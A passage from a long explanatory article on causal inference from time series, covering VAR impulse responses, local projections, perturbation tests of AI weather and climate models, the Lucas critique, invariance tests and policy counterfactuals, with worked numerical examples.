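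With sign restrictions, the researcher specifies only the directions of the immediate effects and keeps every impact matrix that agrees with them. In the example above, she might require that a rate shock raises the rate and does not raise output, and that an output shock raises both. If the surprises have a standard deviation of 1, these restrictions still allow a rate shock of typical size to lower output immediately by anything from zero to one point. She also can't report the direction of this effect as a finding, because she assumed that it was not positive.

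Researchers also use long-run restrictions, such as the assumption that certain shocks have no permanent effect on output. Short records contain little information about the long run, so estimates based on these restrictions can be fragile.

### Estimating the response one horizon at a time

A VAR extrapolates. It estimates how the economy moves from one quarter to the next and then applies that estimate repeatedly, so a small mistake in A carries over into every later response. In 2005 the economist Òscar Jordà proposed a more direct method, called local projection. The researcher runs a separate regression for each horizon:

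output h quarters from now = constant + θₕ × rate now + controls + error

The coefficients θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the impulse response. In the two-equation economy, with enough data, a regression of output three quarters ahead on today's rate and today's output would give a θ₃ of −0.33, the same value as the VAR gives.

The identifying assumption now lies in the choice of controls. Because the regression includes today's output, θₕ measures the effect of the part of the rate that today's output does not explain. Treating that part as a policy shock assumes that output does not react to it within the quarter. Montiel Olea and colleagues stress that researchers can impose the same identifying assumptions with local projections as with a VAR. Two of them, Mikkel Plagborg-Møller and Christian Wolf, showed in 2021 that the two methods estimate the same responses if the record is very long and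 both include many lags. With a limited number of lags, the estimates are close for horizons up to about that number and may differ at longer horizons.

Real records are short, and the two methods often disagree. When Montiel Olea and colleagues re-estimated four well-known applications, covering monetary policy, taxes, government purchases and technology, the gap between the two estimates was often much larger than the VAR's standard error.

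They explain why with a series in which each value is 0.85 times the last one, plus a new shock, plus 0.1 times the previous shock. The true response after two periods is 0.85² + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.81. A one-lag model omits the separate 0.1 effect of the previous shock. According to their large-sample formula, its estimate is centred about 0.04 too low after two periods and about 0.04 too high after ten, when the true response is only 0.22. Local projections are centred on the right values at every horizon, but individual estimates are more scattered because each regression estimates a distant, faint effect directly from noisy data.

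The bias of a VAR can be large even if the model is almost right. Let M be the share of the variance of the model's residual that comes from past shocks it has missed, and T the number of observations. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, in large samples,

bias ÷ VAR standard error ≤ √(T × M) × √(r² − 1)

where r is the local projection's standard error divided by the VAR's. If T is 100, M is only 1 per cent and the VAR's standard error is 0.4 times the local projection's, the bias can reach 2.29 standard errors. A nominal 95 per cent confidence interval would then contain the true response only about 37 per cent of the time. Standard statistical tests are unlikely to detect so small a fault in the model.

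This is a worst case. *Local Projections vs. VARs* (Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2021) simulated thousands of processes that resemble US economic data. At medium and long horizons, local projections had less bias than VARs but much more variance, and VARs usually had lower mean squared error. The 2025 paper nevertheless recommends local projections, or VARs with enough lags to behave the same way, because only these give trustworthy margins of error.

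An economist who picks a short VAR for its steadier coefficients, as the forecasters Shmueli describes would, may forecast well with it. But she will probably be overconfident about the effects of a shock, especially several years ahead.

### Shocking a neural network

A neural network has no lag matrix to multiply, but a researcher can change one of its inputs, run it again and subtract the original forecast from the new one. The difference shows how the network's forecasts depend on that input, but it shows how the system responds only if the change corresponds to a real shock.

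Raising last quarter's interest rate by one point while leaving last quarter's output unchanged is the same as choosing the impact column (0, 1). If a real rate shock also lowers output within the quarter, the network's input is a combination of values that the shock would not produce, and the calculated response will be wrong even if the network forecasts perfectly. Omitted causes can also make the response wrong, as in the example of the barometer and the rain.

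Berrevoets, Curth and colleagues (2021) state such assumptions explicitly in *Disentangled Counterfactual Recurrent Networks for Treatment Effect Inference over Time*, which presents a network that forecasts how patients will fare under different treatments. They assume that a patient's recorded condition can affect the treatment chosen in the same period but not the reverse, and that treatment affects only later outcomes. They also assume that no unrecorded variable affects both treatment and outcome. They say that these assumptions cannot be tested on the data and have to rest on medical knowledge.

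An early study of impulse responses in neural models shows that a model can forecast better without predicting responses better. Cabanilla and Go (2019), in *Forecasting, Causality, and Impulse Response with Neural Vector Autoregressions*, simulated two chaotic series that affect each other weakly, and trained a neural network and a VAR on 850 steps. Over the next ten steps, the network's typical error for one of the series, x, was 0.087, against 0.293 for the VAR. They then added 0.1 to the other series and compared each model's predicted response of x with the true simulated response. Both models predicted almost no response for all twenty steps, but the true response was close to zero for only about ten steps and then became large.

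The test was harsh because it used a single path of a chaotic system. Koop and colleagues define an impulse response by averaging over many possible futures. Under that definition, much of the late response might cancel out, and the models' flat lines might be closer to the truth than they look. But the experiment shows that a large advantage in forecasting did not carry over to predicting the response to the shock.

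Cabanilla and Go also applied the network to the Philippine economy, where nobody knows the true response. They chose money, government spending and remittances from abroad as inputs because each improved forecasts of economic growth. They reported that when they raised the money supply input by about 30 per cent, predicted growth peaked about a year later. They put the gain at around four percentage points, but their own example, a rise from 5.4 to 5.44, is a hundredth of that. The result shows how the network responds, not necessarily how the economy would, because the study did not separate shocks to the money supply from the central bank's reactions to the economy.

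### Perturbing weather models

This kind of test is better suited to weather. A neural weather model's inputs describe most of the large-scale atmosphere, so fewer important causes are missing, and meteorologists know from physics how the atmosphere should respond to many disturbances.

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested whether Pangu-Weather, one of the first neural models to rival conventional forecasts, had learned how air moves or only which patterns tend to follow one another. They started from an average atmosphere for the season and, at every step, subtracted the change the model would have made to that average, so that it stayed constant without a disturbance. Then they added one local disturbance and tracked its effects. They expected it to immediately alter the forecast worldwide, because nothing in the training ruled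 that out.

In the model, disturbances spread outwards at realistic speeds. One experiment started with an area of low pressure in the middle of the atmosphere and no wind around it. After an hour, air was flowing towards the centre at about 5 metres per second. After six hours, the wind had turned to blow around the low, as the Earth's rotation requires.

In another experiment, they placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals deep (normal air pressure is about 1,013) did not intensify, while deeper ones grew rapidly into hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour from the air, even a strong system died out. A disturbance that produced vigorous storms over the Pacific in winter conditions produced much weaker ones in summer conditions. The response depended on the size of the shock and the state of the atmosphere, as expected of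 a realistic nonlinear model.

Hakim and Masanam compared these results with theory and earlier studies but did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. They describe the agreement as qualitative, "if not quantitative". *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) extends their approach to the sea. In one test, the researchers placed a patch of swell in an otherwise calm ocean and found that the neural model captured the main physical processes.

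AI weather models have done less well with much smaller disturbances. In physics-based models, tiny errors grow explosively in storm clouds and then spread to larger scales, which limits weather forecasting to about two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran six AI weather models from starting points that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In their most detailed physics-based simulation, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours. It did not grow this rapidly in Pangu-Weather or in Aurora, a much larger model.

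GraphCast came closest to the physics-based growth rate, but its differences were noise scattered evenly around the globe instead of concentrated where it rained. In two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the same model on a different type of processor, so it was not a property of the atmosphere. After about two days, disturbances grew at similar rates in all the models, physical and neural, so a test with disturbances of ordinary size would not have exposed the problem. They used a single starting date in June 2021, and their standard of comparison is itself a simulation.

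Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A network trained on these data can learn how those motions affect the large-scale weather on average without representing the errors they create. This may be one reason the networks forecast so well.

Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. In the 24-hour version, small disturbances grew slowly and forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, small disturbances grew much more like they do in a physics-based model, but forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. Choosing the more accurate of these two versions would mean choosing the one that responds less realistically to small disturbances.

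Some of that loss of skill may instead come from errors building up, since the 1-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained twelve networks of identical design on a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere. The network that saw every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the large-scale variables were about seven times worse than those of the network with the coarsest data. They add that a neural model that disagrees with a physics-based one is not necessarily wrong.

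Another test corrects a model repeatedly instead of shocking it once. In 1969 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues suggested that winds could be worked out from a history of temperatures, since physical laws link the two. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, ran four AI models freely for 30 days, until their forecasts bore little relation to the real weather. For the next 30 days they replaced the models' temperatures, or in separate runs their winds, with the true values every six hours. They measured how far the uncorrected variables moved towards the truth. By this measure, the effect was 52.2 per cent for Prithvi WxC, 46.2 for Aurora, 42.6 for FourCastNet and 20.5 for GraphCast. Inserting temperatures at all 37 of GraphCast's levels made the model unstable, so they had to leave out the top 11.

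The comparison is imperfect because Prithvi WxC used a different reconstruction of past weather as its truth. A more serious problem is that temperature and wind are correlated in the training data, so a network could fill in plausible winds from temperatures by association alone. The researchers planned a check with temperatures from another source but do not report its results.

*Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) tests models without perturbing them. It takes 772 winter days on which the circulation around the North Pole was close to normal, and looks for earlier wave activity in the atmosphere that helped predict how the circulation would change. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu departed from these relationships in different ways, which their ordinary forecast errors did not reveal. This test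 covers more real situations than a few artificial disturbances can, but it compares predictive relationships, some of which might result from a shared cause.

### Warming the ocean in a climate emulator

Climate emulators are neural networks that simulate the atmosphere for years or decades. Climate scientists want to know how they respond to warmer seas, but the correct response is often unknown. In *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025) used an emulator called ACE2, trained on reconstructed weather since 1940. They warmed or cooled 109 patches of ocean one at a time by up to 2 degrees, ran each case for 12 simulated years, and measured the change in the energy that the whole Earth exchanges with space.

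The map resembled the average of five physics-based climate models, although its local effects were weaker. But when the researchers combined the patch responses with historical ocean temperatures, they did not get the downward trend in the energy balance that climate scientists expect. Part of the reason may be that the reconstructed weather used for training also fails to reproduce the observed trend in the Earth's energy imbalance. No one can observe the true map, and the five models share some approximations, so the resemblance is only moderate support for the map.

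An emulator trained to imitate a physics-based model is easier to check, because the physics-based model can run the same experiment. *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025) reports that the emulator finished the patch experiments about 100 times faster than the physics-based model and gave a qualitatively similar response. It attributes the remaining differences to too little training data.

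Models disagree more about the effects of larger changes. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compared how AI climate models respond when the whole ocean surface is warmed by 2 and 4 degrees. Their responses differed much more than their simulations of the training and test periods. Some models reproduced the extra warming over land that physics-based models and theory predict, while others spread the warming more evenly over land and sea.

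Falasca's experiments suggest why simulating the past well may not be enough to validate a model. He generated a very long record from three equations that mimic some features of the climate. A neural model trained on all three variables recovered both the average response to a shock and the response of the variance. He then changed the equations so that one variable was slow and the other two fast, and trained the network on only the slow one. With noise that depended on the state of the system, the network reproduced the distribution of the slow variable's values well, but the simulated response to a shock faded too slowly. Averaging the record over ten time steps before training brought the response much closer to the true one.

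The result depended on choosing the right variable to model. Modeling either of the fast variables on its own would not have worked, however long the record. Falasca knew which variable was slow in the three-equation system, but he writes that for the real climate there is no general mathematical principle for choosing the right variable from data alone.

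## Stability: do the effects hold when conditions change?

An impulse response describes a system under the conditions that produced the record. A central bank adopting a new policy, or a water company facing a drier climate, needs to know whether the same effects will hold afterwards. If conditions changed during the record, researchers can check whether the effects stayed the same, as Sargent did with the two theories of money.

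A relation is invariant if it keeps its form when other parts of the system change. Invariance is better evidence of a mechanism than a close fit to a single regime, because each change could reveal that the relation is false. The strength of this evidence depends on what changed.

### From Haavelmo's car to Lucas's sellers

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained the idea in 1944 with a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can work out accurately how its top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. The formula is good enough for driving on that road, but it doesn't explain how the engine works and may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold when the parts change. Haavelmo said such laws have a high degree of "autonomy", a term he took from Ragnar Frisch, and that the pedal formula has very little.

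He pointed out that an equation derived by combining several others usually has less autonomy than the original equations, because it fails if any one of them changes. Nobody can tell how autonomous an equation is by looking at it. A long record of stability does not settle the question either, since the relation may have lasted only because nothing disturbed it.

In 1976, Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* made this a famous objection to using economic models for policy. The large models of the time implied that a government could permanently raise output or lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas showed how a model could fit the data and imply this even if the implication was false.

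In his example, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises by more than they expected, they take this partly as a sign of demand for their product and produce more. They don't respond to inflation that they expected. If the response is one for one, and we measure output as a percentage distance from its normal path, then

output = inflation − expected inflation

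Suppose that inflation in each period is 0.9 times its last value plus a random surprise. People who know this will expect 0.9 times the last value, so

output = inflation now − 0.9 × inflation last period

An economist who regresses output on current and past inflation will find coefficients of 1 and −0.9, and the equation will predict output well as long as inflation behaves as before. If the government then kept inflation at 10 per cent, the equation would predict that output would be permanently 1 per cent higher (10 − 9 = 1), a gain of 0.1 per cent for every point of inflation. But output depends on actual inflation minus expected inflation, so once people expect 10 per cent, the long-run gain is 10 − 10 = 0.

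The −0.9 comes from how inflation used to behave, although it appears in an equation about output. If inflation had instead varied randomly around a steady average, the regression would have found a coefficient of 1 on current inflation and 0 on past inflation. The economist would have concluded that a permanent one-point rise in inflation raises output by one point. The true long-run effect is zero in both cases, so her estimate depends only on how predictable inflation was.

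Even the coefficient of 1 can change. In Lucas's model it equals

β × τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where β is how strongly sellers respond to a rise that they know is specific to their product, τ² is the variance of such specific price changes, and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. If β is 2 and both variances are 1, the response is 1. If policy becomes more erratic and σ² rises to 3, sellers learn to put most price rises down to general inflation, and the response falls to 0.5. Lucas expected β and τ² to stay roughly the same when policy changes.

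Lucas's example of tax credits for investment shows how large the errors can be. He puts the cost of capital at 14 per cent a year and depreciation at 15 per cent. If we ignore the tax on profits, a machine bought for 100 costs its owner 29 a year at those rates. A permanent credit of 10 per cent lowers the price of this machine and all later ones to 90, and the yearly cost to 26.1. If the credit lasts only one year, the owner pays 90 plus 12.6 for capital but ends the year with a machine worth 85, because new ones cost 100 again, so the year costs 17.6. The temporary credit therefore reduces the yearly cost by nearly four times as much as the permanent one. Lucas calculated that a credit that typically lasts one year and returns after five would affect investment about 4.5 times as much as a standard method implied, because that method treated every credit as permanent.

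Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts, but noted that forecasters kept re-estimating the equations and adjusting the constants in response to recent errors. This kept the forecasts accurate while the coefficients drifted, so he concluded that success in forecasting was no evidence about the effects of a new policy. He recommended modelling how people make decisions and comparing policy rules that people understand. He thought no model could predict how people would respond to a government that acts without any pattern they can learn.

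### How to test for invariance

The simplest test checks whether an equation's parameters stay constant. A researcher fits the equation separately to the data before and after some date, and sees whether the errors are smaller than with a single fit by more than chance would explain. One common version is the Chow test. Passing shows little unless something relevant changed at that date. In Lucas's example, the output equation would pass every such test as long as inflation followed the 0.9 rule.

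The econometricians Robert Engle and David Hendry addressed this in 1993 with tests for "super exogeneity". An input has this property if a researcher can estimate its effect without modelling the input itself, and if that effect stays the same when the input starts to behave differently. To test this, the researcher first models the input, here inflation, and finds when its average, variability or persistence shifted. She then adds indicators of those shifts to the output equation. If they help to explain output after she has accounted for inflation, the equation is not invariant. For example, if inflation's persistence fell from 0.9 to 0.5, people would expect inflation to be 0.5 times its last value. The coefficient on past inflation would then change from −0.9 to −0.5, and the test could detect the change. By contrast, the corrected British equations for narrow money kept the same coefficients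 when banks began to pay interest on current accounts.

Invariance can also help to find causes. An outcome's relation to its direct causes stays the same when other things change, provided that nothing interferes with the outcome itself. Niklas Pfister, Peter Bühlmann and Jonas Peters used this principle in a method they published in 2019, called invariant causal prediction for sequential data. The method fits a regression for every possible set of predictors and tests whether the coefficients and the size of the errors stay constant over time. It reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

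An invented river shows how this works. Rainfall determines the river's flow, and the flow determines the level of a pond downstream. With each quantity measured from its average, in suitable units,

flow = rainfall + e

pond level = flow + u

where e and u are independent noise with a variance of 1. Rainfall has a variance of 1 for some decades, and then becomes more erratic, with a variance of 4. These are the results of predicting the flow:

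| Predictors of flow | Error variance before the change | Coefficients before | Coefficients after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pond level | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Rainfall and pond level | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Before the change, the pond predicted the flow better than rainfall did, although pouring water into the pond would not affect the river. When rainfall changes, the pond fails the test as the only predictor. The combination of rainfall and pond, which predicts best of all and keeps the same coefficients, passes. Using no predictors fails because the flow itself becomes more variable. The method still gets the right answer because it reports only the predictors shared by all the sets that pass, which leaves rainfall. If something also disturbed the pond, such as a leaking sluice that raised the variance of u to 3, the coefficients in the combined equation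 would become 0.75 and 0.25, and the combination would fail as well.

Unlike Granger's test, the method can detect effects within a single time step. If its assumptions hold, the list of causes it reports will include a false one no more often than a chosen error rate, such as 5 per cent. However, it may report no causes at all. If conditions barely change, every set of predictors passes, including the empty set, so no predictor is common to all of them. If conditions change in a way that affects the outcome directly, every set may fail.

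Hydrologists often calibrate a model on one part of the record and test it on another, which they call a split-sample test. In 1986 Vít Klemeš objected that this test is too easy for a model meant to predict river flow in a different climate, because both parts usually come from the same climate. He proposed using parts with contrasting climates, so that a model meant for a drier future is calibrated on wet years and tested on dry ones.

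Suppose that the first 600 millimetres of rain each year evaporate and the rest reaches the river. While rainfall stays close to 1,000 millimetres, the flow is close to 400, and a model in which 40 per cent of rain reaches the river will seem accurate. In a year with 980 millimetres, it predicts a flow of 392 when the actual flow is 380. In a dry period with 800 millimetres a year, it predicts 320 when the actual flow is 200. Similarly, in a 2012 study of 216 Australian catchments, Laurent Coron and colleagues found that models calibrated on wetter periods tended to overestimate the flow in drier ones.

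### Why calm decades are uninformative

All these tests need conditions to change. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak examined what forecasts can reveal when conditions change little. They re-estimated the Smets and Wouters model at each forecast date, using only the data then available, and compared its forecasts for 1992 to 2006 with those of a VAR and of the Federal Reserve's staff. The model's forecasts were as accurate as the other two sets, and often more accurate.

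But all three were poor. Four quarters ahead, they explained between 2 and 4 per cent of the variation in inflation, even after correction for consistent bias. For economic growth, the economic model explained about 8 per cent and the others 1 per cent or less. A forecaster who knew the average of each series and predicted it every time would have done about as well. Six quarters ahead, the economic model's 95 per cent range for annual inflation was 3.6 percentage points wide.

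Edge and Gürkaynak attribute this to good monetary policy. If a central bank sees inflation coming, it raises interest rates until it expects inflation to return to target, so the only departures from target are those nobody foresaw. An economist with the right model would forecast the target every time, and so would one who believed that inflation is a constant plus random noise and that interest rates don't affect it. Their forecast errors would be identical, but they would disagree about what would happen if the bank stopped responding. An earlier study by Christina and David Romer found that the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts were excellent in the 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation swung widely.

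They even say that the model's poor forecasts may count in its favour, since the model implies that strong policy makes inflation hard to predict. This part of their argument is weak because the constant-plus-noise model has the same implication, as they admit, and they did not work out how much predictability the Smets and Wouters model should leave. Their other conclusion, that a model can't be judged either way by its forecasts from those years, is sound.

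Conditions changed in the 2008 financial crisis, and all the forecasts missed the recession and then its severity. The Smets and Wouters model had no banks or financial markets. Edge and Gürkaynak expected economists to add them, but warned that explaining the crisis would then be no achievement, because a forecast is not truly out of sample if it covers a period the model was built to explain. The real test for the next generation of models would be the first business cycle after their creation.

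### How much the Lucas critique matters in data

Economists call Lucas's argument the Lucas critique, and many responded by building forward-looking models, in which people's expectations depend on policy. The older backward-looking models predict inflation and output from past inflation, output and interest rates. The critique implies that backward-looking equations should change when policy changes, while forward-looking ones should stay the same.

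Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested this in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* using US data from 1966 to 1997. They looked for breaks around 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed how it operated, and at two later dates. The table gives p-values, the probability of a difference between periods at least this large if the coefficients for inflation and output were constant. A low value is evidence of instability.

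| Model | One break, in 1979 | Three known breaks | One break at an unknown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.002 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |

*Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 2003) concludes that some forward-looking models, which are designed to survive a change of policy, may be less stable than backward-looking ones that fit better. The result concerns simple models. In the forward-looking model without persistent shocks, the instability came entirely from the constants, which reflect the average levels of inflation and output, and the model fitted so badly that its predictions of inflation moved in the opposite direction to actual inflation. The backward-looking model also failed the stability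 test when the break could come at any date. Still, the result shows that deriving an equation from a theory of rational decisions does not make it invariant to changes in policy. Estrella and Fuhrer think that every model needs a stability test before anyone uses it for policy.

The backward-looking model may have held up because people really do form expectations by looking back, or because the changes in policy were too small to matter. Rudebusch (2002) examined the second possibility by simulation in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*. He built economies in which people look ahead, so the critique was true by construction. Halfway through each 60-year simulated record, he changed the central bank's rule by about as much as researchers believe the Federal Reserve changed its own. By one estimate, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each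 point of inflation before 1980 and by 1.53 points after 1987. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to each record and applied the Chow test.

When there is no break, the test should still indicate one in 5 per cent of records. Across the combinations of forward-looking economy and pair of rules, the median share of records in which it indicated a break was 6 per cent, and the highest was 15.8 per cent. The test was weak, but the coefficients had also moved very little, and the estimated responses to shocks were much the same under every rule. The main exception came when output was more sensitive to interest rates.

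So a backward-looking model can look stable for decades even if its coefficients depend on policy. This is reassuring for a central bank that wants to respond a little more firmly to inflation, but it doesn't cover Lucas's own example of a government that aims for permanently higher inflation. Such a government is changing its inflation target. Rudebusch left constants out of his equations and noted that he was ignoring any change in the target, where the critique obviously applies.

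He also raised the earlier response to inflation from 0.81 to 1.1 points, because his simulated economies would otherwise have been unstable. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, simulated a central bank whose response was that weak, which allows self-fulfilling beliefs to add to economic swings. When the bank became stricter, the coefficients of the backward-looking model and the variance of its errors changed. Standard tests assume that this variance is constant. After allowing for the change, Surico and Lubik found that the Lucas critique mattered in both simulated and actual data.

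Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, doubts the critique for a different reason. He argues that economic forecasts fail mainly because the means of economic variables shift, not because people respond to new policies. When shifts are sudden, nobody can know how every piece of information bears on the future, and sensible people may prefer a simple forecasting rule that recovers quickly from surprises. Such a rule need not change when policy does. For instance, if Lucas's sellers always expected inflation to equal its last value, the regression coefficients would be 1 and −1 whatever the government did, correctly implying no long-run gain in output. Whether the critique applies to a model therefore depends on how people actually form expectations, which is an empirical question.

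### AI weather models in another climate

AI weather models face a version of Klemeš's problem, because they learn from the climate of recent decades and people will use them in a warmer one. In 2024 Thomas Rackow and colleagues started three such models from the weather of a pre-industrial climate, the present climate and one 2.9 degrees warmer. The models made skilful forecasts in all three, which suggests that much of what they had learned about how weather develops over a few days does not depend on the climate. But two of the models drifted colder in the warmer climate and two drifted warmer in the pre-industrial one, in each case towards the climate of their training data.

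Qiang Sun and colleagues tested rarer conditions in 2025 by retraining FourCastNet without any strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) in its training data. The network forecast ordinary global weather about as accurately as before, so its average accuracy scores did not reveal that it could not forecast category 5 storms. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network kept some skill at forecasting them there. It had evidently transferred what it learned from strong storms in other oceans, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to violent ones.

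Physics-based simulations are the only available reference for a much warmer world, and the AI climate models in *AIMIP Phase 1* already gave widely different results for warmer oceans.

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that general-purpose forecasting networks given only a series' own history can't predict a shift caused by something outside it. They propose scoring such models by how quickly their forecasts recover after an intervention. Recovery speed would be a useful measure of a model as a forecasting tool, but it wouldn't show whether the model has the causes right, because a forecast of "no change" also recovers quickly.

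### Stable coincidences and changeable causes

A relation that has survived many changes may still be spurious if none of them affected the link in question. A barometer's needle has predicted rain for centuries, in wet and dry countries, and will keep doing so until someone moves it by hand. Similarly, in the river example, the pond stayed in the best-predicting equation until something disturbed the pond itself. A researcher needs some knowledge of the system to tell which changes would affect the link.

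A real effect can also change. *Has Monetary Policy Become More Effective?* (2006) fitted a VAR to US data from before and after 1980 and found that a surprise change in interest rates had a smaller effect in the later period. The paper attributes the economy's greater stability after 1980 to the Federal Reserve responding more strongly to expected inflation.

The two-equation economy shows how the effect of a shock can shrink without any change in how households and firms behave. Suppose the central bank doubles its response to output, from 0.3 to 0.6, while the output equation stays the same. A surprise one-point rise in the interest rate still lowers output by 0.2 after one quarter and 0.3 after two. But the bank now lowers the rate faster as output falls, so after six quarters output is only 0.10 below where it would have been without the shock, instead of 0.19. The impulse response depends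 on both equations, so it has less autonomy than either. A test that required the whole response to stay constant would reject a model that describes households and firms correctly. It makes more sense to test whether the output equation stays the same, since that is the one the change in policy should not affect.

Estrella and Fuhrer stress that no stability test covers a kind of change that has not yet happened. Their data ended in 1997. From 2009 to 2015 the Federal Reserve held its interest rate near zero and turned to unconventional policies, such as buying large amounts of bonds. In *From Conventional to Unconventional Monetary Policy*, Dean and Schuh looked for breaks in three standard economic models. All three describe policy by a rule for the interest rate, and Dean and Schuh concluded that such a rule is probably no longer an adequate description. An interest-rate equation could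 have passed every test on the data up to 1997 and still have left out the policies the Federal Reserve was using twelve years later.

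## Counterfactual trajectories: what the model says would have happened

Stability tests rely on changes that took place, but policymakers and historians also ask about hypothetical ones. For example, they ask how a recession would have gone if the central bank had acted sooner, or how many people an epidemic would have killed if governments had done nothing. A model can simulate these paths, but nobody can check them against observations, because the changes never happened.

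### Keep the shocks, change the policy

To compute a counterfactual trajectory, the researcher works out which shocks would have made the model produce the observed record, changes the policy or input, and reruns the model with the same shocks.

Suppose that in the two-equation economy output is again 1 point above normal and the interest rate is 2 points above. The model forecasts output of 0.4 for the next quarter, but actual output is 0.9, so the shock to output was 0.5. The researcher calculates the later shocks in the same way. She then holds the rate at its normal level of 0 from the start and runs the output equation again.

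| | Recorded output | Recorded rate | Shock to output | Output with the rate at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This quarter | 1.00 | 2.0 | | 1.00 |
| One quarter later | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| Two quarters later | 0.12 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| Three quarters later | −0.06 | | 0.1 | 0.69 |

For example, output one quarter later would have been 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.30. According to the model, high interest rates ended the boom.

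A forecast with the rate at 0 would give 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51 because it leaves out the shocks. The counterfactual trajectory includes every shock from one stretch of history, whereas an impulse response shows the effect of a single shock. In a linear model, the trajectory equals the record plus the impulse responses to the rate shocks that would have held the rate at 0.

Any model of this kind will reproduce the record exactly, even with badly wrong coefficients, because the inferred shocks absorb everything the equations miss. Reproducing the record therefore doesn't test a counterfactual, and the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers can check the measured effects that go into the calculation, run the calculation on artificial data with a known answer, or see whether other reasonable models give the same path.

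### A central bank with a different rule

Central bankers usually want to compare rules, such as responding to inflation more or less strongly. The Lucas critique applies to these comparisons because people who know about a new rule may behave differently. One solution is to build a model of how households and firms plan ahead, change the rule in the model and solve it again. The answer then depends on the whole model being right. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed another method in 1995, which needs only the measured effects of a policy shock. The researcher adds a policy shock each period to put the interest rate where the new rule would have set it. But people in this calculation never learn about the new rule, so the interest rate it sets surprises them every period.

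McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, use several policy shocks that all become known at the start. Some take effect at once, while others are "news shocks", announcements that policy will depart from its usual rule at a later date. They prove that, in a broad class of models, the measured effects of these shocks under the old rule are enough to work out what would happen under a new one.

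A small example, adapted from a draft by McKay and Wolf (2021), shows how this works. A boom lasts two quarters, and people look one quarter ahead:

output this quarter = 3.5 − rate this quarter + 0.5 × output expected next quarter

output next quarter = 4 − rate next quarter

The bank's rule sets the rate equal to output. We want to know what would happen if it set the rate at three times output instead. An economist who has never seen the two equations can find out, provided that she has measured two effects under the old rule:

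- A surprise one-point tightening this quarter lowers output by 0.5 and leaves the rate 0.5 higher, because the bank's rule takes back half of the rise as output falls.
- The announcement of a one-point tightening next quarter does the same to next quarter's output and rate. It also lowers both output and the rate by 0.125 this quarter, because people expect a weaker economy.

She then looks for the combination that makes the rate three times output in both quarters. It is a two-point tightening in each quarter, with both known from the start.

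| | Output this quarter | Rate this quarter | Output next quarter | Rate next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| New rule, solved from the equations | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Old rule plus the two known shocks | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Old rule plus a new surprise each quarter | 1.125 | 3.375 | 1 | 3 |

The second and third rows agree because people in this economy care only about current and expected interest rates. A rate of 3 affects them the same way whether it comes from a strict rule or from a lenient bank that has announced an unusual tightening. The last row uses the method of Sims and Zha. In the first quarter people still expect the old rule, and therefore an output of 2 in the next quarter, so they spend more than they would if they knew about the new rule.

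The theorem needs two main assumptions. The first is that policy affects people only through current and expected future interest rates. McKay and Wolf show that many standard models satisfy this, including the Smets and Wouters model. Models in which people draw inferences from the central bank's actions do not, and the best-known example is Lucas's own work on sellers with incomplete information. The second assumption is that the economy responds linearly, so the method suits comparisons of ways to smooth out booms and slumps, but not the study of a new inflation target.

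In practice, evaluating a new rule that applies over many quarters requires as many different policy shocks, and economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf use two. The shocks that Romer and Romer identified from the Federal Reserve's records move the interest rate fairly briefly, while those that Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi derived from market reactions move it more gradually. McKay and Wolf choose the mixture that comes closest to satisfying the new rule, in the least-squares sense. They apply this method to a shock that makes investment less productive, under five alternative policies. The mixtures satisfy four of the policies quite accurately, including a target for total spending, but they cannot keep the interest rate fixed, as the fifth policy requires.

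### Can the data supply the ingredients?

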